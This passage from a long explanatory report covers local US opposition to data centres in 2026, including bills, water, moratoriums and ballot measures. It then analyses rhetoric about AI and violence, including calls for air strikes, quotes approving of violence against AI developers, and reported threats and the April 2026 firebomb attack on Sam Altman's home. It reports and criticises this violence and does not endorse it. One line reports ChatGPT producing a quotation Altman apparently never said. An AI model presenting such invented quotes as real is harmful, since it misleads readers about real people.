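Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026), asked, "When they make infrastructure improvements, who does that cost go to?" She thought it went to the utility's other customers, and it can. A utility that builds lines and power stations for a data centre recovers the cost over many years, and regulators decide how much each class of customer pays. If the data centre pays an ordinary industrial rate, households may cover part of the cost. They also risk paying more if the data centre closes early or never uses the power it asked for. Supporters reply that a very large customer helps pay for the existing grid, which can lower other people's bills. This can also happen, particularly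 where the grid has spare capacity, so the effect on bills depends on the contract and the place.

Several states have acted on the complaint that data centres raise bills. McGuireWoods lists ratepayer-protection laws in Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey, and Pennsylvania now makes developers pay for their own energy infrastructure. California has ordered its utility regulator to report on how data centres affect the grid and customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. These measures don't prove that data centres have already raised bills in a particular town.

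Published figures for water use differ by a factor of ten, mostly because they describe sites of different sizes. Webhosting Today's *11 US States Want to Ban Data Centers* (2026) gives 5 million gallons a day for a large data centre, as much as a town of 50,000 people uses. The Washington Examiner cites an International Energy Agency figure of about 530,000 gallons a day for a 100-megawatt site. At that rate, a site would need to draw more than 900 megawatts to use 5 million gallons a day. A few campuses are that big, but most projects that towns argue about are smaller.

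Developers point to closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water instead of evaporating it. Critics answer that even an efficient system can strain local supplies at the scale of a big AI campus, as TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports. Cooling with less water also often takes more electricity. The effect on water supplies depends heavily on the site. Half a million gallons a day might be trivial beside a large river but serious in a county that depends on one aquifer. The cost of pipes and treatment works matters too. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside put the national cost of meeting data centres' cooling demand by 2030 at between $10 billion and $58 billion, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the forecasts are.

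Noise from cooling equipment and backup generators is a very local complaint. People half a mile away may hear nothing even when it is constant for those next door. Developers can reduce the noise that reaches homes by moving or shrinking the building. DC Blox withdrew a 50-megawatt proposal near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024 after complaints about noise and appearance. Three months later it proposed a single-storey building a third of the size, farther from homes.

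### Farmland, jobs and secrecy

The loss of farmland is small nationally but can be large for the neighbours. A developer in Culpeper County, Virginia, asked to rezone 426 acres near a Civil War battlefield, and in June 2024 the planning commission unanimously recommended against it. A farmer who wants to retire may welcome a developer's offer, so these disputes sometimes set one landowner against the neighbours.

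Supporters of data centres point to jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Opponents answer that most of the jobs are in construction and end when the building is finished, since a data centre needs few people to run it. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to stop or restrict data centres, argues that the promised benefits "rarely materialize" and that tax breaks drain public budgets. The guide is a campaign document, and its claim about benefits is overstated if it means that towns get nothing. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits for one proposed project, according to Route Fifty. Supporters' tax argument is stronger than their jobs argument when a town taxes the site in full, but much weaker when it has waived most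 of the tax.

Residents can't judge such a deal without seeing its terms, so secrecy angers people who might otherwise have been persuaded. Developers want confidentiality so that landowners don't raise their prices and competitors don't learn their plans. This argument is reasonable while they are buying land, but much less convincing once they have asked a public body to change the zoning. In Culpeper, residents were arguing about a $12 billion project without knowing who would use it, though reports suggested Google or Meta.

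Opposition comes from both the left and the right. Data Center Watch reviewed the public statements of politicians in districts with large proposed projects and found that 55% of those who publicly opposed the projects were Republicans. Conservatives more often objected to tax breaks and people on the left to environmental damage, while both worried about the power grid.

### What Data Center Watch counts

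Most of the national totals in the press come from Data Center Watch, which 10a Labs owns. Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* describes 10a Labs as a firm that does AI research and red-teaming (attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses). Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports and calls itself nonpartisan.

| Period | Estimated value of projects blocked or delayed | Opposition groups identified |
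|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | $64 billion | 142 |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | $68 billion | 843 |

Local opposition affected 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026 and 45 in the second. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* calls the first quarter a record and says it roughly matched the whole of 2025, although the quarter's $130 billion is about a sixth less than the 2025 total given in The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). TechSpot reports that the projects affected in the second quarter still made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period.

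Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if the authorities refused it or the developer withdrew it in response to opposition, and as delayed if its timetable has slipped while the developer keeps seeking approval. Delayed projects made up $46 billion of the first $64 billion it counted. Of the $18 billion blocked, $14 billion was a single proposal in Arizona by the developer Tract, which withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby that August. The first proposal still counted as blocked because Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project. Its totals are therefore a decent measure of how much trouble developers are having, but a poor one of how much computing power the country will go without.

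Data Center Watch also defines opposition broadly, including groups that only want stricter rules or higher taxes on data centres and groups that oppose a related power plant. The number of groups it counted more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then rose by only ten in the second. Opposition may have spread very fast and then levelled off, but part of the jump could come from a more thorough search. Data Center Watch warns against blaming delays on opposition alone, because projects also stall over finance, power supply and ordinary regulation.

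A separate count by the firm Relae covers only cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of them and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae valued these projects at $64 billion, which matches Data Center Watch's first total only by coincidence.

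### Local moratoriums

The number of US towns and counties with restrictions on data centres passed 500 in August 2026, according to a count by the news site The Information cited in *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026). The same article cites a count by the news site Heatmap of more than 530 restrictive local laws in 42 states. Hunter gives a lower number from a research lab affiliated with the University of Virginia, which counted only moratoriums still in force and found more than 300 in early November. The August figures also include permanent bans and other restrictions.

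Local governments appear to be passing fewer moratoriums. Of those the lab reviewed, they passed 73 in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. The most common length is one year. Officials usually say they need the time to write rules on zoning, water and energy.

Many of the places that have banned or paused data centres had no specific proposal to block. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in a neighbouring town across the Minnesota border. Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month moratorium in August because developers had approached its neighbours. Independence County, Arkansas, has banned new data centres until 2031 because of its limited water supply. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) found that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities are going to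 rural areas.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data-centre industries, checked each project in areas with moratoriums and concluded that only three, with about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned there, were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Companies expect to switch on 38 gigawatts nationally in 2027. The moratoriums usually did not cover a project's site or permit, or did not affect its timetable, for instance because the project already had its approvals.

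SemiAnalysis left out the pause in Texas and didn't count projects that were refused or withdrawn, which is how most of Relae's 16 ended. Its method would also miss a developer who never applied in a county because of the ban. Still, construction is not coming to a halt, despite reports that 500 places have restricted data centres. Opponents seem to have more effect when they fight a particular project than when they win a general pause.

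### State moratoriums

A statewide pause is harder for developers to avoid. Legislators filed more than 300 data-centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums. The bills mostly apply to large sites, with thresholds such as 50 megawatts in South Dakota and 100 in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. Maine came within one House vote of passing the first statewide moratorium.

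On 4 June New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centres above 20 megawatts, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order with a higher threshold of 50 megawatts. Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that the order suspends discretionary state environmental permits until officials finish a study of the industry's effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. It exempts some data centres, including those that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education.

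In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told state agencies to halt approvals until they had audited the demand for power and water. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called the directive "all hat and no cattle" and wanted a special legislative session. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that other governors and legislatures hesitated to follow New York.

### Polls and the November 2026 elections

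Americans dislike the idea of a data centre near them more consistently than they dislike AI. A Gallup poll that Stan cites found 71% opposed to one in their area, and TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a lower figure from another survey. In Ohio, which has more than 200 data centres, 71% of respondents to a Bowling Green State University poll in October favoured a temporary ban on new ones. An older survey in Data Center Watch's first report found that most Americans supported building data centres in general but were sceptical about projects in their own communities.

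On 3 November voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures that favoured data centres, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures.

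The result is lopsided even for an unpopular industry, though these places weren't a random sample, because measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already organised and angry. Some measures were only advisory, and others were mild. Grove City, Ohio, for example, now requires voters to approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, but developers can still make their case to them. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been campaigning on the same issues for years.

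It is much less clear that data centres decided who won office, though Democrats campaigned on them heavily. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers", and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after promising a complete pause. By one estimate, her pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned projects, depending on its terms. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to DCD's *NBC exit poll*.

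Democrats were much more likely to give that answer, and many of them would presumably have voted Democratic anyway. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that the issue probably didn't flip many votes, although it gave Democrats a favourite line of attack. Exit polls record what mattered to voters, which isn't the same as what changed their minds. The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think about data centres, because voters were deciding only that issue.

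### An occupation in Amsterdam

Three days after the US elections, several hundred activists occupied the site of a data centre that Microsoft plans to build in Amsterdam. AFP's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026) reports that they were answering a call for two days of protest across Europe. DCD's *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe* identifies the campaign behind the call as Stop Dirty Data Centres.

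The Dutch protesters used direct action as part of a continent-wide campaign, while the typical American group forms in one county and attends planning meetings. American opponents have an unusually large number of official ways to stop a project, from rezoning votes to recall elections, so they have less need for direct action such as occupations. Data Center Watch has begun covering opposition in Europe, Australia and South Africa, where people make much the same complaints as Americans about the power and water that data centres use and how officials approve them.

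### How far the aims overlap with those of AI-risk campaigners

People who fear extinction from AI and people who fear for their water supply can both oppose the same data centre, but they rarely give the same reasons. The Local Progress guide draws on a toolkit by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. It describes the building boom as a corporate power grab and lists bills, water, pollution and tax breaks as problems. Its case against data centres does not rest on AI escaping human control. The common themes in Data Center Watch's first report were also local.

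The difference matters when a developer offers a compromise. A company that pays for its own power, recycles its water and builds farther from homes has dealt with most of the neighbours' complaints, but not with the objections of someone who thinks the models themselves are dangerous. Moving the project to the next county may also satisfy the neighbours, as Tract's move in Arizona might have, but the same chips would still train the same models there.

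AI-risk campaigners could still benefit from local opposition, since scarce sites and slow permits make computing power more expensive. If SemiAnalysis is right about the moratoriums, that effect is small so far. The two causes have also begun to share some organisations and protest dates. Food & Water Watch was a partner in the national walkout to freeze AI on 20 October, and on the same day people rallied in Virginia Beach for a statewide moratorium on data centres. But a one-year pause to write zoning rules is far less than the worldwide treaty PauseAI wants, and most people who voted for limits in November were voting about their own town.

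## What campaigners, companies and the public say about AI and violence

People fighting a data centre in their own county mostly argue about bills, water and noise. The fiercest language about AI comes from the dispute over whether it could cause human extinction. One side thinks a few companies may kill everyone, and the other thinks delaying AI leads to deaths. Each side accuses the other of "calling for violence", a phrase people apply to very different statements.

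### Five kinds of statement

Most of the disputed language falls into one of five kinds.

- A forecast of harm predicts a disaster without asking anyone to commit a crime. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in March 2023 that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects every human to die shortly afterwards.
- Moral blame accuses particular people of being wicked, often of being murderers. On a podcast in October 2024, Stop AI's co-founder Sam Kirchner wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with "attempted murder of eight billion people", as Techdirt reports.
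- A call for state force asks governments to make people comply, in the end with police or armies. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article also proposed air strikes on data centres, as a way to enforce an international ban.
- A call for illegal damage to property urges people to wreck or burn something. In April 2026 Yudkowsky collected examples of people taunting campaigners, including an X user who asked Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, "why don't you go bomb a data center?"
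- Approval of violence against people, or a call for it, treats hurting someone as deserved or useful. Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other founder, wrote in September 2024 that if people treated AGI developers with precautions to match the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head".

Reichstadter's sentence is hypothetical and doesn't instruct anyone, but it is hard to read as anything other than approval. The user who questioned Elmore was mocking the campaigners and seems to have meant that her nonviolence proved her insincere. The user probably didn't want a bombing, but the question, taken literally, suggests sabotage more plainly than anything Kirchner or Reichstadter said in these examples.

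Some statements can be categorised only in light of later events. Goldman reports that in December 2025 a member of PauseAI's public chat server wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The message could easily have meant writing to Congress. Four months later, police arrested the member over the attack on Sam Altman's home. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him and found no explicit call for violence.

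Zvi Mowshowitz, who also fears extinction from AI, distinguishes forecasts from blame in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, a blog post from the days after that attack. He thinks people who believe that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" should say so, because it is a claim about cause and effect. But he wants them to stop calling people "murderers" or "evil", even if they think the words are accurate, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves.

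This rule is sensible, but the distinction it draws is smaller than it seems. Anyone who accepts that an executive is knowingly gambling with every life on Earth can conclude without help that the executive is a "murderer". Still, using the word shifts attention from a policy to a person, who can be targeted at home.

### Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time

Yudkowsky refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published on 29 March 2023, he proposed an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold (GPUs are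 the chips that train AI) and sign agreements to stop the work moving abroad.

Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. The strike would enforce a treaty that didn't yet exist, and could hit a country that had never signed it. States would carry it out, and Yudkowsky did not ask any private person to attack anything.

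Readers disagree about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposed treaty is a call for violence, partly because they disagree about what the phrase covers. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, debated the question with AI engineer John Alioto in April 2026 in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Shapira compared the proposal to a tree of possibilities, with force on one branch, where someone defies the treaty and diplomacy fails. He thinks describing the whole tree by that branch is misleading. Any law with penalties similarly allows for force if someone defies it.

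Alioto objected to the policy because he thought nobody could justify the high probability of doom it rests on. He also thought it was reckless in itself, since people work in data centres and Yudkowsky made no exception for allies or for a site underneath the Kremlin. Shapira asked whether he would support the treaty if he came to believe in the danger. Alioto said no, because he wasn't a military expert and violent rhetoric doesn't help.

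Shapira has the stronger argument about the ordinary meaning of the words. People who want a no-fly zone are asking their government to shoot down aircraft if necessary, and few would say they are inciting violence. But Alioto is right that an air strike would probably kill people who had nothing to do with the decision to build.

The countries that never signed are a harder problem for Yudkowsky, whose defence of the article, added on 30 March, rests on the difference between lawful and unlawful force. A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that attacking countries whether or not they have signed goes well beyond a treaty "with teeth". Yudkowsky had conceded on 31 March that most agreements bind only their signatories and that his idea was extraordinary. He offered Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent.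 Another commenter on the TIME article replied that the strike was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it. The UN Security Council condemned the strike at the time. The proposal is therefore a call for state force, but that force would be lawful only if the alliance first changed international law.

Critics have also attributed things to Yudkowsky that he didn't write. In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he complains that accelerationists quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters" or "nuking" them. Neither phrase is in the article. The Vice headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* has more basis, because he did want diplomats to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He explained on 31 March that he meant the risk of another country retaliating and that he still opposed any first use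 of nuclear weapons.

In an off-the-cuff remark on a podcast, Yudkowsky once imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban. A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* mentioned the remark, and another reader added that he had later retracted it and apologised for the example.

### The remark about burning down labs

The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a journalist who hosts the podcast *For Humanity*, as its director of public engagement. The centre promised in *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* to make AI risk a "kitchen-table conversation". Critics then circulated clips from his podcast, including one with a remark about the public destroying AI labs, and the centre dismissed him.

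People disagree about whether Sherman's remark was a prediction or a call for illegal damage. A forum user called dirk, in *dirk's quick takes*, describes it as a prediction that members of the public would try to destroy the labs if they understood the risk. A critic in the same thread describes Sherman as saying that people *should* burn down the labs. A podcast host can also move from one to the other within a sentence by predicting the arson in a tone of approval.

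Sherman made the remark on his own show, not on the centre's behalf, so it is misleading to present it as the centre's position. One commenter couldn't tell from the centre's brief announcement whether it was bowing to public pressure or hadn't known about the remarks when it hired him. Several others thought it had treated him unfairly. The critic replied that public speakers also reach listeners who are unwell or already inclined to violence. In November 2025, when Kirchner disappeared after allegedly threatening OpenAI staff, Sherman publicly begged him not to do anything violent and warned that violence "would fail miserably".

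### What company leaders forecast

Altman was warning about the end of the world years before PauseAI existed. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* quotes him in 2015 saying that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. He wrote in a blog post that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. In 2023 he told an audience that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us".

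In May 2023, Sam Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*).

These quotations are real, but others in circulation may not be. When a Gizmodo writer asked ChatGPT for Altman's warnings, it produced a line about things going "lights-out wrong" that he doesn't appear to have said on the programme in question.

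Other leaders talk in similar terms. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that Elon Musk has called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Dario Amodei doubts that society is mature enough for the power AI will give it.

Altman has explained why someone with these fears might build the technology anyway. In 2023 he wrote that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from people's, could do grievous harm, but so could an autocratic regime that built superintelligence first. He concludes that a careful company should stay in the lead. Yudkowsky starts from much the same forecast but concludes that nobody should build the technology.

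Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, wants company leaders to be open about risks but to avoid "doomerism". This is difficult because even the 2023 statement, which was sober in tone, described an apocalyptic risk. A company that believes extinction is possible can avoid melodrama, but it can't make the risk sound small without misleading people.

Forecasts of job loss touch on more people's daily worries. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. That July, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some categories of work, such as customer support, would be "totally, totally gone". In April 2026 Musk proposed that the federal government send people cheques for a "universal high income" to deal with unemployment caused by AI.

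Gizmodo argues that when AI companies tell the public their products will take jobs, they are advertising to investors, governments and companies that buy software. Some evidence supports this. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Jack Dorsey cut the payments company Block nearly in half and hinted that AI was the reason, and that its shares rose by as much as 25% the next day. But a leader can believe a forecast that also helps the share price. Amodei presented his as a warning that others in the industry were playing down the danger.

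Leaders have also described AI as unstoppable. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei called its progress "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop", but argued that people could still steer it. Two months later Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." By September 2026 Amodei was calling for a slowdown and Altman had backed the call, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's earlier claim that AI's progress could not be stopped. If AI is unstoppable, voting and protesting against it are pointless. Someone considering violence would need to believe that too, though describing AI as unstoppable is not a call for violence.

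After the attack on his home, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that the people he calls doomers have a dark view of humanity. Platformer noted that Altman's own post used the same existential language. By September the companies were unsure how to present AI's benefits amid so many horror stories, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and some of the newest warnings came from Anthropic's staff.

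### Accelerationists, delay and taunts

Accelerationists also forecast mass death. They argue that if AI will cure diseases, slowing it down kills the people those cures would have saved. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023, calling such preventable deaths "a form of murder". He combined a forecast with moral blame, as Kirchner did when he accused OpenAI's executives of attempted murder.

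The argument depends on how much danger a delay would avoid, and the word "murder" doesn't help settle that. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent all of those deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points would then prevent as many deaths on average as it allowed. Someone who thinks the risk is near zero, or that a pause wouldn't reduce it, will reasonably see only the harm in waiting, while someone who puts the risk at 10% or more will probably think a year's delay is worth it.

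Mowshowitz reports that some people in favour of faster AI have threatened or called for violence against its opponents, on the theory that anyone who delays a cure is a murderer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, said in April 2026 that an investor had called for violence against him that day. Abrams notes that the investor Peter Thiel gave lectures in 2025 warning of a "luddite antichrist", which puts people who want to slow technology down on the side of ultimate evil.

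Taunts are better documented. After the attack on Altman's home, several X users argued that anyone who really expected AI to cause extinction would be violent, so campaigners who condemned the attack must be cowards or frauds. One wrote that the campaigners "have no beliefs worth dying or killing for". These users were mostly trying to expose what they saw as hypocrisy, and some presumably meant to show that the forecast of extinction was absurd, but a desperate reader might take their argument seriously.

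Yudkowsky gives such readers a practical reason to ignore the taunts. He argues that accelerationists would be afraid to provoke violence if they thought it would hurt their cause, so their taunts suggest they expect it to help them. He adds that the taunters are "bad apples and not a bad barrel".

### Why campaigners reject violence

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack. Stop AI said the suspect had earlier joined its online forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. The group told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising now mattered more because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

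High stakes justify violence only if violence would reduce the danger, a step the taunters' argument leaves out. Yudkowsky argues in detail that it wouldn't. He says a ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere, because a system built in Iceland could kill people in California. If one company closed, others would buy its chips, and if one researcher died before making a discovery, someone else would make a different one a few months later and AI would keep advancing. Closing 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He applies the same reasoning to local bans on data centres, which he thinks may keep electricity cheaper but won't prevent extinction.

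On this view, only an international law could work, and its force should be something people can predict and avoid. Yudkowsky applies this to Altman too, saying he should have to fear the law as everyone does, but not anything else, "nor fire in the night".

One commenter on his essay objected that an attacker might hope to frighten executives into stopping, which wouldn't require any of them to be irreplaceable. Another doubted that only states can use force legitimately, citing Parliament's war against Charles I. Others were uneasy that the essay spends much more time on whether violence works than on whether it is wrong.

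Yudkowsky's case is strongest against attacks on individuals, because the industry has many researchers and a huge amount of money to replace them. Frightening executives seems at least as likely to win them sympathy and make them hire more guards as to change their plans. The complaint about morality is fair if applied only to the essay, but when people asked him whether terrorism would be justified if it did work, he said no and referred them to an older essay arguing that ends don't justify means. Mowshowitz suggests that campaigners dwell on effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral.

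### Online reactions to the April 2026 attack

Many people online cheered the attack. Roytburg found comments on Instagram and TikTok posts about it, including "He's not scared enough", "Based do it again" ("based" is slang for admirable) and "FREE THAT MAN HE DID NOTHING WRONG". Older commentators in more formal outlets mostly expressed sympathy for Altman.

Roytburg interprets this as a generational divide, which is plausible but unproven. She compares comments on platforms popular with young people to columns by professionals, so part of the difference may be between anonymous comments and signed articles. People who comment on a post are also a poor sample of those who see it. A Gallup poll she cites found that about a third of Generation Z Americans were angry about AI and nearly half were afraid of it. The poll did not measure support for violence, which is much more extreme than anger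 about a technology.

Many commenters compared the suspect with Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. Some activists called the suspect a hero because of the comparison, according to The Week's *AI: The backlash turns violent*. The suspect had reportedly made the comparison himself earlier, in a post about "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs". Supporters of Mangione often describe the killing as revenge on an industry that harms ordinary people, and the same story is easy to tell about attacks on the AI industry. The story also needs a recognisable villain, and Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) suggests that Altman fills that role because OpenAI is the only AI company many people can name.

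Few of the people cheering seem to have been AI-risk campaigners. One Reddit user predicted more violence if "commoditization of what it means to be human" continued, which is a complaint about dignity. Mowshowitz found the Instagram comments the scariest reaction, and thought they came from the general public and had nothing to do with extinction. Alex Hanna, who researches AI's social effects, told Roytburg that most people angry at AI are ordinary consumers who feel let down by companies' promises.

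### What US law allows

The First Amendment protects most of this language, including much of the ugliest. Two Supreme Court cases set the main limits.

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a filmed rally about taking revenge on the government. Ohio had convicted him of advocating violence. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), it protected a protester who had said that the crowd would take the street "later", because he was referring to an indefinite future time rather than imminent action.

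*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned Billy Counterman, who sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of them about her dying. A true threat is a statement that seriously conveys that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence, even if the speaker does not intend to carry it out. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker knew others might well take the words as a threat of violence and sent them anyway. Colorado's courts had not required this proof, so the Court set the conviction aside.

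| Kind of statement | Incitement under *Brandenburg*? | True threat under *Counterman*? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of harm | No, because it urges no crime | No, because the speaker isn't promising to commit violence |
| Moral blame | No, unless the speaker also urges an imminent crime | Not by itself |
| Call for state force | No, because it asks governments to act | No, when it proposes a law or treaty |
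| Call for illegal damage to property | Only if the damage is intended, imminent and likely | Only if the speaker seriously means to do it in a way that endangers people |
| Approval of or call for violence against people | Approval alone, no; a call, only if violence is intended, imminent and likely | Only if the speaker recklessly conveys a serious intent to hurt someone |

Yudkowsky's article is nowhere near incitement or a true threat. Reichstadter's sentence about a bullet is probably lawful too, since he names no time or target and does not say he will shoot anyone. "Do it again", typed under a video, expresses approval and a vague wish. The same words shouted to an armed crowd outside Altman's gate could be incitement. A message telling an executive "I'm coming to your house tonight" could be a true threat even if the sender never left home. Other laws can also apply, notably the law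 against solicitation, which covers seriously asking someone to commit a particular crime.

A Gizmodo writer asks why the government doesn't jail AI executives for "making terrorist threats" when they say their product might end life on Earth. Executives who warn that their product may get out of control aren't saying they intend to hurt anyone, so the warning wouldn't meet the legal test for a true threat.

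The Sherman thread shows why the legal test rarely ends an argument. When the critic called the remarks "perilously close" to incitement, dirk cited *Brandenburg* and replied that they contained no call for violence. But the critic was claiming that a responsible speaker wouldn't talk that way, not that Sherman had broken the law. The First Amendment restrains governments, so the Center for AI Safety could dismiss Sherman for lawful speech, just as Stop AI could threaten to ban someone for raising the subject of violence.

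## Attacks on and threats against AI companies and their staff

Few people have gone beyond hostile words to violence against AI companies. Between November 2025 and September 2026 there was one alleged attempt to kill an executive, several threats against staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a night of vandalism in Montreal. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone or led to a conviction. Most of the details come from police, prosecutors and the companies, and have not been tested at trial.

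### The OpenAI lockdown of November 2025

Just before 11 a.m. on Friday 21 November 2025, someone called San Francisco police about a man allegedly making threats and intending to harm people near OpenAI's offices. That afternoon OpenAI told its staff in the city to stay inside. A member of its communications team wrote on the company's Slack that a named person from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been to its offices before. Wired's report of the message, reposted as *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, left out the name. Others identified the man as Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's co-founder.

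The caller and the OpenAI employee both gave second-hand accounts of what Kirchner had allegedly said or intended, and neither passed on a message he had sent to the company. That makes the threat harder to assess, but OpenAI had good reason to be careful because Kirchner had protested at its offices and had reportedly talked of abandoning nonviolence.

Kirchner disappeared at about the same time, and it is unclear what became of him. No attack is known to have followed, and he isn't known to face charges over the alleged threat.

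### The attack of 10 April 2026

The most serious case began at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Sam Altman owns in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters, roughly three miles away, with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, and found incendiary devices and kerosene on him.

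This account comes from *Criminal Complaint* (2026), a sworn statement by the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos that federal prosecutors used to obtain an arrest warrant. It only had to show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime, so Villalobos left out facts that weren't needed for that. Cameras filmed the man at both places, and Villalobos concluded that Moreno-Gama appeared to be the offender at each.

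Moreno-Gama has denied all the state charges, but in public his lawyers have argued mostly about what he intended and how ill he was, rather than whether police arrested the wrong man.

### The alleged motive

Police also found Moreno-Gama carrying a three-part document that he appears to have written. Villalobos reports that Moreno-Gama emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas on the day of the attack.

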